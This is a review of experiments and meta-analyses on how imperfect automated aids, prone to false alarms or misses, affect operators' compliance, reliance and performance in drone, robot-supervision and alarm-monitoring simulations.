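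Their own analysis pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. The gain was 0.73 where the AI alone was better than the person, and 0.39 where the person was better. An aid that is worse than its user can therefore still help, as the combination formula predicts.

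The result is different when the person and AI together are compared with whichever was better alone. Where the AI was better alone, the two together fell short of it by 0.53.

The results of the newest and largest pooled analysis look similar. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers, and they repeat the process as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with an AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with an AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by an effect size of 0.35.

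The strongest predictor of how much an AI helped was again whether the person or the AI did better alone. People gained by a wide margin when the AI did better, but not when they did better than the AI. Neither analysis estimates a reliability below which an aid does harm, but they support the rule that an aid helps more the better it is compared with its user.

Both pooled studies probably make aids look more helpful than they are. In each, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, a pattern that can arise when researchers or journals prefer to publish successes. The gains also varied widely between experiments, and over 90% of that variation reflected differences in the experiments' true effects rather than chance.

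The pooled experiments also differ from the work of an operator supervising several vehicles. *AutoAnalysis* excludes rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so an ordinary engine alarm would not have qualified. The 2024 analysis sorted its experiments by factors including task, data, participants and type of AI, but not by whether participants had other work to do at the same time. That factor separates most of the gains from the losses in the FAA's table.

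Two other recent works also count against a fixed threshold. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's information as independent even though some of it overlaps with what they already know. When the overlap is less than half, even a very weak AI improves the person's decisions. When it is more than half, a weak AI makes them worse, and the greater the overlap, the more capable the AI must be to help. An operator whose alert and gauge both depend on the same sensor would be in the second situation.

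*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which 110 people answered a question, received advice from an AI and then answered again. Four groups had an AI that was right 66% of the time, and a fifth had one that was right 55% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 55% to 73%. The group with the 55% AI improved from 57% to 78%, which was as high as any other group reached. Among the four groups with a 66% AI, people improved more when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The groups were small (21 to 23 people each), but all five improved with an aid that was right less than 70% of the time.

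### When operators stop checking

Schuler pooled studies to find out how people respond to an aid, regardless of how it affects their performance. The search covered work published from 1996 to mid-2021 in which people did at least two tasks at once, one of them with an imperfect yes-or-no aid. Of 20,485 records, 22 studies qualified.

People relied on the aid more when it was more often right. For each percentage point increase in the share of alerts that were true, the share people obeyed without checking rose by about 0.74 points, and the share they checked fell by about 0.52 points. Similarly, for each point increase in the share of silences that were correct, the share they trusted without checking rose by 0.89 points, and the share they checked fell by 0.90 points.

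Once more than about 70% of alerts are true, people on average follow them without checking more often than they check them. The same is true of silences once more than about 60% of them are correct.

Very few studies measured checking. The line for obeying alerts is based on 93 data points from 12 articles, but the line for checking them is based on 21 from three. For silences, the checking line is based on 20 data points from two articles. One unusual experiment could move either crossing point considerably.

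Schuler notes that the 70% figure for alerts is close to Wickens and Dixon's, and concludes that people tend to check an aid when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The match is probably a coincidence, because Wickens and Dixon's percentage is the share of all events that the aid judges correctly, while Schuler's is the share of alerts that are true. The engine aid was 90% reliable, but most of its alerts were false, so it would be well above the first threshold and far below the second.

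The right point to stop checking also depends on the job. Under the cost rule for alerts, an operator should stop at 70% only when the loss from a check is 30% of the loss from acting on a false alarm.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer a cursor and look for threats in a simulated drone's images over 100 trials. Exactly 70% of the aid's alerts were true, right at the crossing. In the last 25 trials, the students obeyed an average of 54% of the alerts without checking. But 15 or 16 of them obeyed more than 90% unchecked, about as many obeyed fewer than 10%, and only about ten were in between.

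### Whether performance collapses below 70%

Later papers have come to treat the regression result as a rule, without the wide interval or the warning about two studies from one laboratory. Schuler and Yang write that Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid correct less than 70% of the time "may not be worth using". Masalonis, Messina and colleagues (2013) presented the FAA's analysis at a conference as *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance*. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) cites that version for the statement that 67% reliability is associated with performance gains.

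The rule has some support. Two analyses with different measures put the crossing at 0.70 and 0.65. The harmful aids were also in the simulations most like an operator's real job, where people carried out a mission and monitored a system as a secondary task. Four of the ten comparisons from those two studies showed a statistically significant loss, all with aids rated at 60% or 64%. Designers of systems for busy operators have reason to give those results more weight than gains in a visual search task performed alone.

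But the agreement between the two analyses is weak support, because nine of the FAA's 12 studies were already in Wickens and Dixon's pool. Neither analysis suggests that performance collapses below 70%. On the FAA's fitted line, performance drops by about 0.3 standard deviations when an aid's reliability falls from 72% to 68%, the same as when it falls from 92% to 88%. Aids well below 70% have often helped people with a single task. For a busy operator, 70% may be too low a threshold, since the 80% aid in the drone simulation brought no improvement.

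The pooled evidence supports the claim that aids with many errors can make a busy operator worse at the aided task. It also suggests that the reliability at which this stops depends on the operator's skill, their other work and how the experimenter counts events, so "collapse below 70%" is not a fair summary.

Rein and colleagues did not think their own figure was good enough to set a standard for controllers. They recommended realistic air traffic control simulations that vary the aid's reliability directly. They also wanted controllers to help decide which encounters between aircraft should count, so that an aid would get no credit for staying silent about two aircraft that no controller would worry about.

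## Experiments with one vehicle: false alarms against misses

Experimenters can compare the harm done by false alarms and misses by giving two groups of operators aids that are wrong equally often, one through false alarms and the other through misses. Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and their colleagues at the University of Illinois ran several such experiments in the 2000s, most of them with a simulated drone. They took their predictions from Meyer's model, in which false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Their findings on misses agree with the model. False alarms seemed to cause more kinds of harm than it predicts, although later experiments have produced conflicting results on this.

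### The drone simulations

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) reported two experiments in which pilots flew a simulated drone and searched for targets while an auditory alert helped them watch four gauges for system failures. Each gauge had a green and a red zone, so pilots could check an alert with little more than a glance. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

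Dixon and colleagues later described these data more cautiously, saying that false alarms appeared to have affected both kinds of behavior but that the measures of the other tasks were too insensitive to confirm this. Pilots in these simulations also encountered only two or three errors of the type their aid mainly made.

Wickens and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 39 student pilots and an eye tracker. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alert, and two had the alerts rated 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The experimenters told pilots whether the alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect. In the table, "busy" means the pilot was inspecting something in the camera image, and "quiet" means ordinary flight.

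| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, quiet | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Looking time spent on the camera image, quiet | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Looking time spent on the gauges, quiet | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| System failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a failure, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
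| Time from alert to first look at the gauges, busy | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

All four groups flew to the right places and reported what they saw there about equally well. Performance suffered on the target search and the gauges, which the pilots evidently treated as less important.

Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but they detected no more failures. When an alert sounded, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with a perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look. They then seem to have spent about seven more seconds checking that the alert was true, because their first looks were 11.5 seconds slower than the perfect-aid group's and their responses were 18.5 seconds slower. Pilots had 30 seconds to respond to a failure before the simulation announced that they had missed it, so these delays used up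 most of the available time.

In quiet flight, every group detected every failure, and even the bad aids cut the response time from 7.2 seconds to about three. The same alert halved detection a few minutes later, when the pilot was busy.

One result did not fit Meyer's model. The false-alarm-prone aid missed only one failure in ten, so pilots using it had little reason to watch the gauges while it was silent. But they looked at the gauges about as much as pilots without an aid, and twice as much as pilots with a perfect aid. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made the pilots distrust the whole system. The evidence is thin because the eye-tracking comparisons included only seven or eight pilots per group.

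Dixon and colleagues summarize a companion experiment in which Wickens, Dixon and Johnson moved the imperfect aid to the harder task of finding targets and gave pilots a perfect alert for the gauges. False alarms disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did.

### Thirty-two false alarms or thirty-two misses

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the weaknesses of the drone simulations. Their joystick task measures performance continuously, and each student with an imperfect aid encountered 32 errors of one kind instead of two or three.

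The experiment divided 32 students into four groups of eight, with no aid, a perfect aid, the false-alarm-prone aid or the miss-prone aid. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. A bar showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and two numbers above gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation. With an ideal value of 5,500 and a permitted deviation of 800, for example, a reading of about 5,975 was safe. Students had to work this out while keeping a drifting cursor on target. Any failure or false alarm came between the fifth and twelfth seconds of a 30-second trial. The screen then flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right. The students knew which kind of error their aid made, and the instructions gave both tasks equal priority.

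| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed with the aid's true alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with the aid's correct silences | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
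| Agreed with the aid when it was wrong | – | – | 35% | 5% |

Assuming no bias toward either answer, the sensitivities correspond to about 94% correct for the unaided students (3.03), 85% with the false-alarm-prone aid (2.04) and 90% with the miss-prone aid (2.61). The unaided students were therefore far better than an aid that was right 60% of the time, so it could add almost nothing and could only distract them. Sensitivity clearly fell with the false-alarm-prone aid. The smaller drop with the miss-prone aid was not statistically significant, and that group had seven students after the experimenters dropped one very poor performer.

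Students with the miss-prone aid behaved as Meyer's model predicts. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, and when the aid did sound an alert, they responded as fast as the perfect-aid group. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long as the perfect-aid group to respond to a true alert. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were double-checking the gauge after each alert. They still accepted about a third of the false alerts, evidently because the check was hard.

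### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance

The joystick data are the main evidence against a strict separation of compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues counted tracking error only from the start of each trial until a failure or an alert occurred. Students had nothing to respond to during that time, so differences between groups should reflect how much attention students gave the gauge while the aid was silent.

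Students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the cursor far worse than the perfect-aid group, although their aid never missed a failure and they should have tracked equally well. Their tracking error averaged 243, against 182 for the miss-prone group. The experiment's technical report gives averages of 98 for the unaided group and 131 for the perfect-aid group, but it describes the perfect-aid group as the better trackers, so the two numbers are probably swapped. Either figure is far below 243. The gap remained when the analysis included only trials with no failure and no alert. This rules out a few bad trials with alerts as the cause and shows that the students were looking at the gauge when they had no need to.

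Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, each alert pulls attention away from the cursor, and the false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials while the miss-prone aid sounded on eight. Second, a false alarm is an obvious mistake while a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms may leave students with the general impression that the aid is bad. Third, the students may have been reading the gauge ahead of time so they could judge the next alert.

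Dixon and colleagues doubt the last explanation because this group was slower to decide. But it might have been even slower without the preview. Reading ahead was sensible because an alert came on nine trials out of ten, within a known seven-second window, and judging it took mental arithmetic. If the students were reading ahead to prepare, they did not distrust the aid's silence, and the effect should shrink in real operations, where hours can pass between alerts.

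Compliance and reliance are probably separate but linked, although both could instead express a single level of trust. If false alarms lower that trust a lot and misses lower it a little, the smaller loss might make someone glance at a gauge but not hesitate after an alert. That would produce the pattern in the tracking errors and response times, and Dixon and colleagues concede that those results can't exclude it. Their figures on agreement count against it, because students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed less with true alerts than students with the miss-prone aid did, but more with correct silences. A single level of trust can't be both lower and higher in the same group. The eye-tracking data have the same crossed pattern, since the false-alarm-prone group was slow to look after alerts and the miss-prone group looked more during silence.

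The best evidence of a link comes from Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, whose participants searched blurred grids for the digit 3. They saw a red or green cue on every trial and learned afterwards whether their own answer was right, so both kinds of error were easy to notice. Participants relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct but did not use them at all when 75% were, although the green cues were right 90% of the time in both conditions. Lowering the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how people treated the red ones, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the finding is hard to explain by interruption or unnoticed misses.

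Four experiments on alarms in a simulated chemical plant suggest the opposite. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) gave some students an alarm that was false 90% of the times it sounded and whose silences were right 98% of the time. When these students could check the raw data, they checked almost every alarm and almost none of the silences, so the false alarms had not reduced their reliance on the silences. The researchers had shown them a table of the aid's exact hits, misses and false alarms beforehand, which most operators never get. A light also appeared for each container of product as it arrived, so they had no waiting period in which to read ahead. This fits the preview explanation of the joystick results but does not explain the grid result.

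### The cry-wolf effect

Manzey and colleagues review two early experiments on the cry-wolf effect. Getty and colleagues found in 1995 that people responded promptly when at least 39% of alerts were true and much more slowly when only 25% were. In the same year, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that for most people, the percentage of alarms they responded to roughly matched the percentage that were true, so they answered about half the alarms if half were true.

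This habit, called probability matching, is a poor strategy when a person can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, ignoring them all is right 70% of the time, while responding to a random 30% is right 58% of the time.

Manzey and colleagues studied how people respond to alarms they can check. Their 256 participants sorted containers of a chemical while doing other work, such as calculating how much raw material to order. An alarm went off for 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

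In the first experiment the 56 students had no raw data. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, another 16 responded to some of them, and three obeyed nearly all. When 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, most students obeyed nearly every alarm.

In the second experiment, 80 other students could open a heat image that settled the question, which took them away from the other task for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Nobody ignored as many as 90% of the alarms, and in the two groups with the least trustworthy alarms, only two of 32 students ignored more than half. These two groups made the right decision after 98% and 95% of alarms, more often than the groups whose alarms were mostly true.

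Checking so many alarms reduced the number of orders the students completed. In the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, they completed about 60 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. When 10% of alarms were true, there were about 42 alarms per 100 containers, four of them true. Under the scoring rules, checking all of them instead of ignoring them gained an estimated 16 points, but completing 14 fewer orders lost 21, so the students checked slightly too often.

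In a third experiment, with 60 students, making the check almost twice as long changed little. Adding a third task, a sequence of valve operations, had a larger effect in the fourth experiment, which also had 60 students. The 12 students with the least trustworthy alarms again ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90%. But where 30% of the alarms were true, checking was still the most common response.

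The lesson for drone operators is that they will check alerts they would otherwise ignore if gauges are close at hand and they have time to look. The pilots in the eye-tracking study also had gauges and usually looked at them after an alert. They finished what they were doing first, so the cry-wolf effect delayed their checks.

### Which error people fear more

People in these experiments worried more about misses than about false alarms. Students in the chemical plant experiment were willing to obey an alarm that had a 10% chance of being false but not to ignore one that had a 10% chance of being true, although either mistake lost them the same number of points.

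Students were also quick to doubt silences. In the second experiment, they checked none when 98% of silences were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. The scoring gave them no reason to check the less reliable silences, since each check gained them 0.28 points on average but lost them roughly one point in orders. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, students checked only about 9% of such silences.

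Gérard and Manzey had reported a similar imbalance in 2010. Compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of true alerts dropped 20 percentage points, from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only 5 points, from 98% to 93%. The two changes are closer in size when measured as errors, because false alerts tripled, from 10% to 30%, and wrong silences rose to three and a half times their earlier rate, from 2% to 7%. People may simply be reacting to how many times more often the aid is wrong.

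Another reason may be that missing a real event feels worse than reacting to a false one. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this with 72 students and the same kind of blurred grids. Each grid appeared for one second, and a student could give up two points to see it again for three seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake was above 10%. Half the students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

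Only the story students were given differed. It mattered most for the false-alarm-prone aid and hardly changed how they used a miss-prone or evenly balanced one. With the false-alarm-prone aid, students who thought they were screening for cancer often checked both when it gave an alert and when it stayed silent, while those who thought they were sorting tissue checked least of all. The balanced aid's "target" and "no target" answers were each right 80% of the time, but students checked "no target" more often.

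Wiczorek and Meyer think reliance is the more fragile of the two behaviors, because relying on an aid that is wrongly silent leads to the error people most want to avoid. If so, anything that makes an aid look bad, including false alarms, will send operators back to the raw data when the aid is silent. The experiment supports this view but doesn't prove it, because the grids in the tissue condition still either contained a 3 or didn't, so those students may also have felt they were looking for something.

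### When more false alarms helped

Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did better with more false alarms, a result that designers can cite in favor of low alert thresholds. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box while a small traffic map showed other aircraft, with a new one appearing every ten seconds. An alert warned when another aircraft seemed likely to come within three miles, and the pilot then clicked on it to indicate a change of course.

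Both versions of the alert were about 75% reliable. Twelve pilots used one that made ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 events. Twelve others used one with a lower threshold, which made four misses and 16 false alarms. The second group tracked more accurately, with an average error of 245 against 274, and was far better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89. The two groups' response times were about the same overall, but the second group took roughly a second longer when the tracking was easy.

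Meyer's model predicts the gain in tracking for an aid that misses less. The gain in sensitivity is too large for the aid to explain. Under the formula for combining two sources, a pilot would need a d′ of at least 3.0 alone to reach 3.38 with an aid of 1.54. Pilots that good should not have fallen to 1.89 with the other aid, which was nearly as sensitive. The two groups may have differed in skill. Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that much of the difference remains unexplained. They suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to develop, but the second group was not slower overall.

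They also warn that the cry-wolf effect could outweigh the benefit where events are rare and far fewer alerts are true. In the second group, about 70% of alerts were true.

An aid that misses some failures can also help. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, had 65 students steer a cursor, balance fuel tanks and watch four engine gauges. The alarms never sounded falsely but caught only 69%, 75%, 88% or 94% of failures. Students with an alarm detected 91% to 96% of failures, including those the alarm caught, compared with 73% for students without one.

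Even the worst alarm improved detection, despite being just below the 70% crossover point, but its users had to put more effort into monitoring. Over half an hour they shifted their gaze from the cursor to the gauges, until they watched the gauges much as students without an alarm did. Their tracking was better than any other group's at first but got worse while the other groups improved, and by the last ten minutes all the groups tracked equally well. They shifted their attention when the alarm was silent, not after it sounded, as Meyer's model predicts for an aid whose only errors are misses.

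### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the experiments with both false alarms and misses. The second and third columns show the share of alerts that were true.

| Experiment | Alerts true, more false alarms | Alerts true, more misses | How the operator checks | Aid with worse detection | Aid with worse concurrent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone simulation, Wickens and colleagues | 75% | 88% | Leaves the camera image for the gauges | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone, by a doubtful margin |
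| Joystick and gauge, Dixon and colleagues | 56% | 100% | Mental arithmetic | False-alarm-prone | No clear difference |
| Cockpit traffic, Wickens and Colcombe | about 70% | 78% (even split of errors) | Looks at a nearby map | Even split | Even split |

The drone pilots' alerts were true about as often as those of the pilots who benefited from a lower threshold, so the share of true alerts alone does not explain the disagreement. Three other differences probably matter more.

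The experiments made different comparisons. Wickens and Colcombe's "miss-prone" alert made as many false alarms as misses, so its users already had to check alerts. Six more false alarms added little to that burden, while six fewer misses gave them more freedom to look away. In the Illinois drone and joystick experiments, the miss-prone aid almost never raised a false alarm, so its users could respond to an alert without hesitating. Adding false alarms does more harm when an aid has almost none than when it already has many.

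The experiments also differed greatly in how much checking an alert disrupted the operator's other work. A pilot who already looks at a traffic map every few seconds loses little by glancing at it after an alert. A student who must do arithmetic for each alert loses a lot, and a drone pilot who is zoomed in on a building has to abandon the inspection. Each false alarm does more harm when checking is more disruptive.

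In the drone simulation, the miss-prone aid is worse if the purpose of the flight is finding targets, and the false-alarm-prone aid is worse if the main concern is losing the aircraft. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid found 75% of the targets and detected 42% of the failures that came while they were busy. Pilots with the miss-prone aid found 61% of the targets and detected 58% of those failures.

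All these experiments also differ from real flights in how visible the errors are. The drone pilots heard a loud alarm when they had missed a failure, and the students with the joystick saw a red flash. A real operator may never learn that an aid missed a target. Nearly all the errors the operator noticed would then be false alarms, which might reduce reliance more than they did in the laboratory.

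In collision avoidance, the two errors have especially unequal consequences, since a miss can destroy the drone while a false alarm may only waste a maneuver. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how an imperfect aid's bias toward misses or false alarms affects trust and dependence in a simulated collision-avoidance task.

### Graded alerts

With a single alarm threshold, reducing misses increases false alarms, and vice versa, so an obvious remedy is to use two thresholds. A graded alert, also called a likelihood alarm, might show red when the evidence of a problem is strong and amber when it is weak.

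The engine aid from the opening example shows how graded alerts could help. At its middle threshold, it raised 116 alerts, 18 of them true. If it showed red when the evidence also passed the high threshold and amber otherwise, there would be 15 red alerts, ten of them true, and 101 amber alerts, eight of them true. With the earlier costs, an operator who is tracking a moving target should ignore all 116 plain alerts, at an expected loss of 1,800 units. With graded alerts, that operator should obey the red ones and ignore the amber ones, reducing the expected loss to 1,050. An operator with time to spare should check every alert with or without the colors.

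Wickens and Colcombe tested graded alerts in both of their experiments and found no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking error was higher with graded alerts (282 against 265), mainly when the alert was a colored border rather than a voice. Responses were quicker with graded alerts when the tracking was easy but slower when it was hard, which is when an operator most needs help.

Their version was a weak test of the idea because it gave pilots one more signal to interpret but very little new information. Amber meant that the other aircraft would pass at three or four miles, at the boundary between a conflict and a safe distance, and about half of the amber alerts were real conflicts. The red alerts were correct 81% of the time in the first experiment and 71% in the second, almost the same as the plain alerts they replaced (78% and 72%).

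Some other studies have found that graded alerts help. Wickens and Colcombe cite one by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, in which graded alerts improved performance on the alerted task when the tracking was difficult. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that graded alerts improve decisions when people have no other information. In Bartlett and McCarley's colored-dot task, people could also see the evidence for themselves, and giving them a number for the strength of the aid's evidence did not help.

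Drone operators usually have both an alert and gauges to check it against. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey studied this combination in two experiments with several concurrent tasks, examining the mix of alert types and the effort of checking. Both should matter, by the arithmetic of the engine example. Grades can save an operator time only if they separate alerts worth checking from those that aren't, and only if the operator is too busy to check them all.

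## Experiments with a team of vehicles: how reliability changes performance

In most of the one-vehicle experiments, the aid sounded an alert and left the response to the operator. Someone who supervises several vehicles also has to keep changing their routes as the mission develops, and an aid can work out those routes. The US Army Research Laboratory built RoboLeader, a program that does this for teams of ground robots. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) describes an experiment in which the researchers made RoboLeader's proposals wrong in controlled ways. Chen and Barnes gave a fuller account in a 2012 paper, reprinted in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013).

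### The RoboLeader experiment

Forty adults from the Orlando area each supervised four simulated robots through two missions of about 30 minutes. Their main job was to find ten insurgents carrying weapons. Each robot's video appeared as a thumbnail too small to identify anyone in, so the operator had to click to enlarge it. About 600 civilians were in the scene. In one mission there were also 600 friendly soldiers, who carried weapons too and made the search harder.

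Occasionally a robot needed a new route because of an event, such as a report of a hostile area to avoid or a high-priority area to visit. An icon appeared on the map for every real event. RoboLeader drew a new route, and the operator could accept it with a click or change it by dragging points. If RoboLeader missed the event, the operator had to notice the icon and draw the route.

Operators also had to reset any of four gauges that went out of range and type answers to spoken questions that came every 30 seconds. Five times per mission, the screen went blank and a question appeared, such as which areas the robots had already searched. Researchers use questions like these to measure situation awareness, or how well the operator knows what is going on.

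Each operator worked with one of four versions of RoboLeader, with ten people per version. The experimenters told the operators which kind of error to expect and roughly how reliable the program was.

| Version | Real events per mission | Real events with a proposed route | False proposals | Proposals that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone, 60% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| False-alarm-prone, 90% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
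| Miss-prone, 60% | 10 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Miss-prone, 90% | 10 | 8 | 0 | 100% |

The "60% reliable" miss-prone version helped with only two of ten events. It is 60% reliable only if its silence during ten quiet stretches of the mission also counts as correct.

The next table averages the results over both reliability levels and both crowd sizes.

| Measure | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|
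| Required route changes made | 97% | 71% |
| Insurgents found | 84% | 59% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 20% | 35% |
| Time to reset a gauge | 4.2 s | 3.6 s |
| Spoken questions answered correctly | 84% | 85% |
| Workload, as operators rated it (0 to 100) | 69 | 76 |

The differences in route changes, insurgents found and situation awareness were statistically significant. The others were not.

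Reliability mattered less than the type of error. Operators whose RoboLeader was 90% reliable made more of the required route changes and rated their workload lower than those whose RoboLeader was 60% reliable. Among operators with a miss-prone RoboLeader, the share of route changes made rose from about 66% at the lower reliability to 76% at the higher one. Reliability had no clear effect on the search for insurgents, situation awareness or answers to the spoken questions. Operators whose RoboLeader was 60% reliable and prone to false alarms found more insurgents on average than those whose RoboLeader was 90% reliable and prone to misses.

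In the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, false alarms did more damage. They probably did less harm with RoboLeader because they were rarer and easier to check. An operator got at most nine proposals in half an hour and could check each one by looking for an icon on the map.

### Why the miss-prone versions did worse

Chen and Barnes attribute the result to where operators had to look. If RoboLeader might miss an event, the operator has to keep searching the map for new icons instead of watching the video. This is the loss of reliance that Meyer's model predicts for misses. It would also explain why the same operators had better situation awareness, since they would have needed the map to answer questions about which areas the robots had searched. Chen and Barnes inferred this scanning from the scores because they did not track eye movements.

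They also considered whether drawing routes by hand was to blame, but the evidence is against it. Operators with the 60% miss-prone version had to draw eight routes and those with the 90% version only two, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of insurgents they found. In a companion experiment, which also compared four robots with eight, a perfectly reliable RoboLeader handled all six route changes for one group while another group drew the routes unaided. The two groups found about the same number of targets.

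But the miss-prone missions also had ten real events, while the false-alarm-prone missions had five. Operators in the miss-prone missions therefore had twice as many icons to notice and routes to consider, whoever drew the routes, and more reasons to look at the map. The difference in events alone could have lowered the number of insurgents found and raised situation awareness. The comparisons that Chen and Barnes use to rule out hand-drawing can't rule this out, because both groups in each comparison faced the same number of events.

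The route figures add to the doubt about constant scanning. If the miss-prone groups accepted RoboLeader's proposals as readily as the false-alarm-prone groups did, about 97% of the time, then operators with the 60% version must have found nearly five of the eight missed events on their own, while operators with the 90% version would have found almost none of their two. If the operators with the 90% version were scanning the map constantly, they were doing it badly, yet they still found fewer insurgents than the false-alarm-prone groups. With ten people per group, this is only suggestive, but it fits the explanation based on extra events at least as well as the one based on constant scanning.

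### A gunner who also controls a robot

An earlier Army study used the same two kinds of error in a different job. The planned Mounted Combat System, a tank-like vehicle, was to have a commander, a driver and a gunner, with nobody assigned to control the platoon's ground robot. A computer model of the crew's workload suggested that the gunner had the most attention to spare. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) had 24 students do the gunner's job and control the robot at the same time.

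As the simulated vehicle drove along a route for 15 minutes, the student turned a gun sight to find ten hostile targets and report ten civilians. An aid indicated the direction of hostile targets, but not civilians, with an icon on the screen and a belt that vibrated on the matching side of the body. The student also answered spoken questions and looked for targets through a robot's camera. Depending on the session, the student only watched the robot's video, supervised the robot as it drove itself and sent back still images for the student to examine, or steered it with a joystick.

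Both versions of the aid were 60% reliable. One cued all ten hostile targets but also gave eight false cues, while the other cued two of the ten and gave no false cues.

| Targets found | False-alarm-prone cues | Miss-prone cues |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets from the vehicle | 66% | 55% |
| Civilians from the vehicle | 36% | 49% |
| Targets through the robot's camera | 77% | 76% |

In an earlier experiment with perfect cues, students found more than 80% of the hostile targets. The false-alarm-prone cues also pointed at every hostile target, so the students who used them must have ignored or put off some true cues. Students with miss-prone cues found far more than the two targets that the aid pointed out, so they must have searched for the others themselves.

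The number of civilians a student noticed indicates how much the student looked around without being prompted. Students noticed more civilians with the miss-prone aid, which is consistent with gunners not relying on the aid to alert them to every target. In the earlier experiment, students with perfect cues did better at gunnery and the robot task than students without cues, but noticed fewer civilians.

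The effect of error type on the robot task depended on how students controlled the robot. When they only watched the video, error type made no difference. When the robot drove itself, they did better with miss-prone cues (74% of targets against 64%), and when they steered it, they did better with false-alarm-prone cues (77% against 64%). Chen and Terrence suggest that misses harm the concurrent task only when that task is demanding. The steering result fits this explanation, since steering is the most demanding of the three. But supervising a self-driving robot was also harder than watching video, and students did better with miss-prone cues in that condition.

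### Differences between operators

Chen and Terrence suspected that earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on false alarms and misses partly because people differ in how well they focus and switch attention. Their students filled in a 21-item questionnaire on this ability, with statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another." High scorers found more hostile targets with the miss-prone cues, and low scorers found more with the false-alarm-prone cues. The same pattern held for targets seen through the robot's camera.

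High scorers apparently distrusted both aids. They ignored many of the false-alarm-prone aid's cues, including correct ones, and kept searching when the miss-prone aid was silent. Low scorers relied on the aid, which worked well when it flagged every target and badly when it flagged two targets out of ten. Chen and Terrence also saw signs that low scorers relied more on the miss-prone aid as the robot task got harder, but this trend was not statistically significant.

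This could explain the conflicting results, because a sample with many good multitaskers would make false alarms look worse, but the evidence is thin. Only 12 students used each aid, so splitting them by score leaves about six per group. Chen and Terrence also report the same kind of effect as significant for civilians, but their test statistic of 3.6 is below the roughly 4.5 needed for significance with a sample this size.

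The RoboLeader experiment reproduced half of the pattern. Low scorers again did worse than high scorers with a miss-prone aid in nearly every task. With the 60% version, they made 60% of the route changes, against 73% for high scorers. With the 90% version, both groups made 76%. But high scorers no longer did badly with false alarms. Chen and Barnes think this is because checking took less effort. The gunners had to look back and forth between two monitors, whereas RoboLeader's operators could check by looking at an icon on a map that was on the same screen as everything else.

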